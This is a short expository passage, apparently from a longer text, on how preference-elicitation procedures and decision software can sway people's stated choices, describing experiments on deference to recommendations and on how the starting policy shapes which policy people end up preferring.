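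Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text, had nothing at stake, and could not see both answers again. Someone who had spent an hour comparing P2 with P3 would probably notice a swap. Still, the result gives developers reason to be careful with systems that tell people what they prefer.

People may also defer to software. In one experiment, people rated five coffee shops for a chance to win a voucher for their favourite. When they changed their rankings after using decision software, they followed its recommendation. They could have learned from the analysis or simply trusted it. To find out which, a developer could get participants' consent to a test in which some of them receive a recommendation based on someone else's answers. If those participants followed it as often as the others followed their own, they would be deferring to the software.

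Random assignment can reveal other effects of the procedure. Suppose the developer splits a large group at random, starting half at P1 and half at P5. Most of the first half finish at P2, and most of the second at P4. The developer could then show everyone both policies side by side, with sample answers from each. If nearly everyone picks P2, the starting point had misled the people who finished at P4. If each half keeps its choice, the starting point has helped to create the preference, so whoever picks the starting point is partly choosing the policy.
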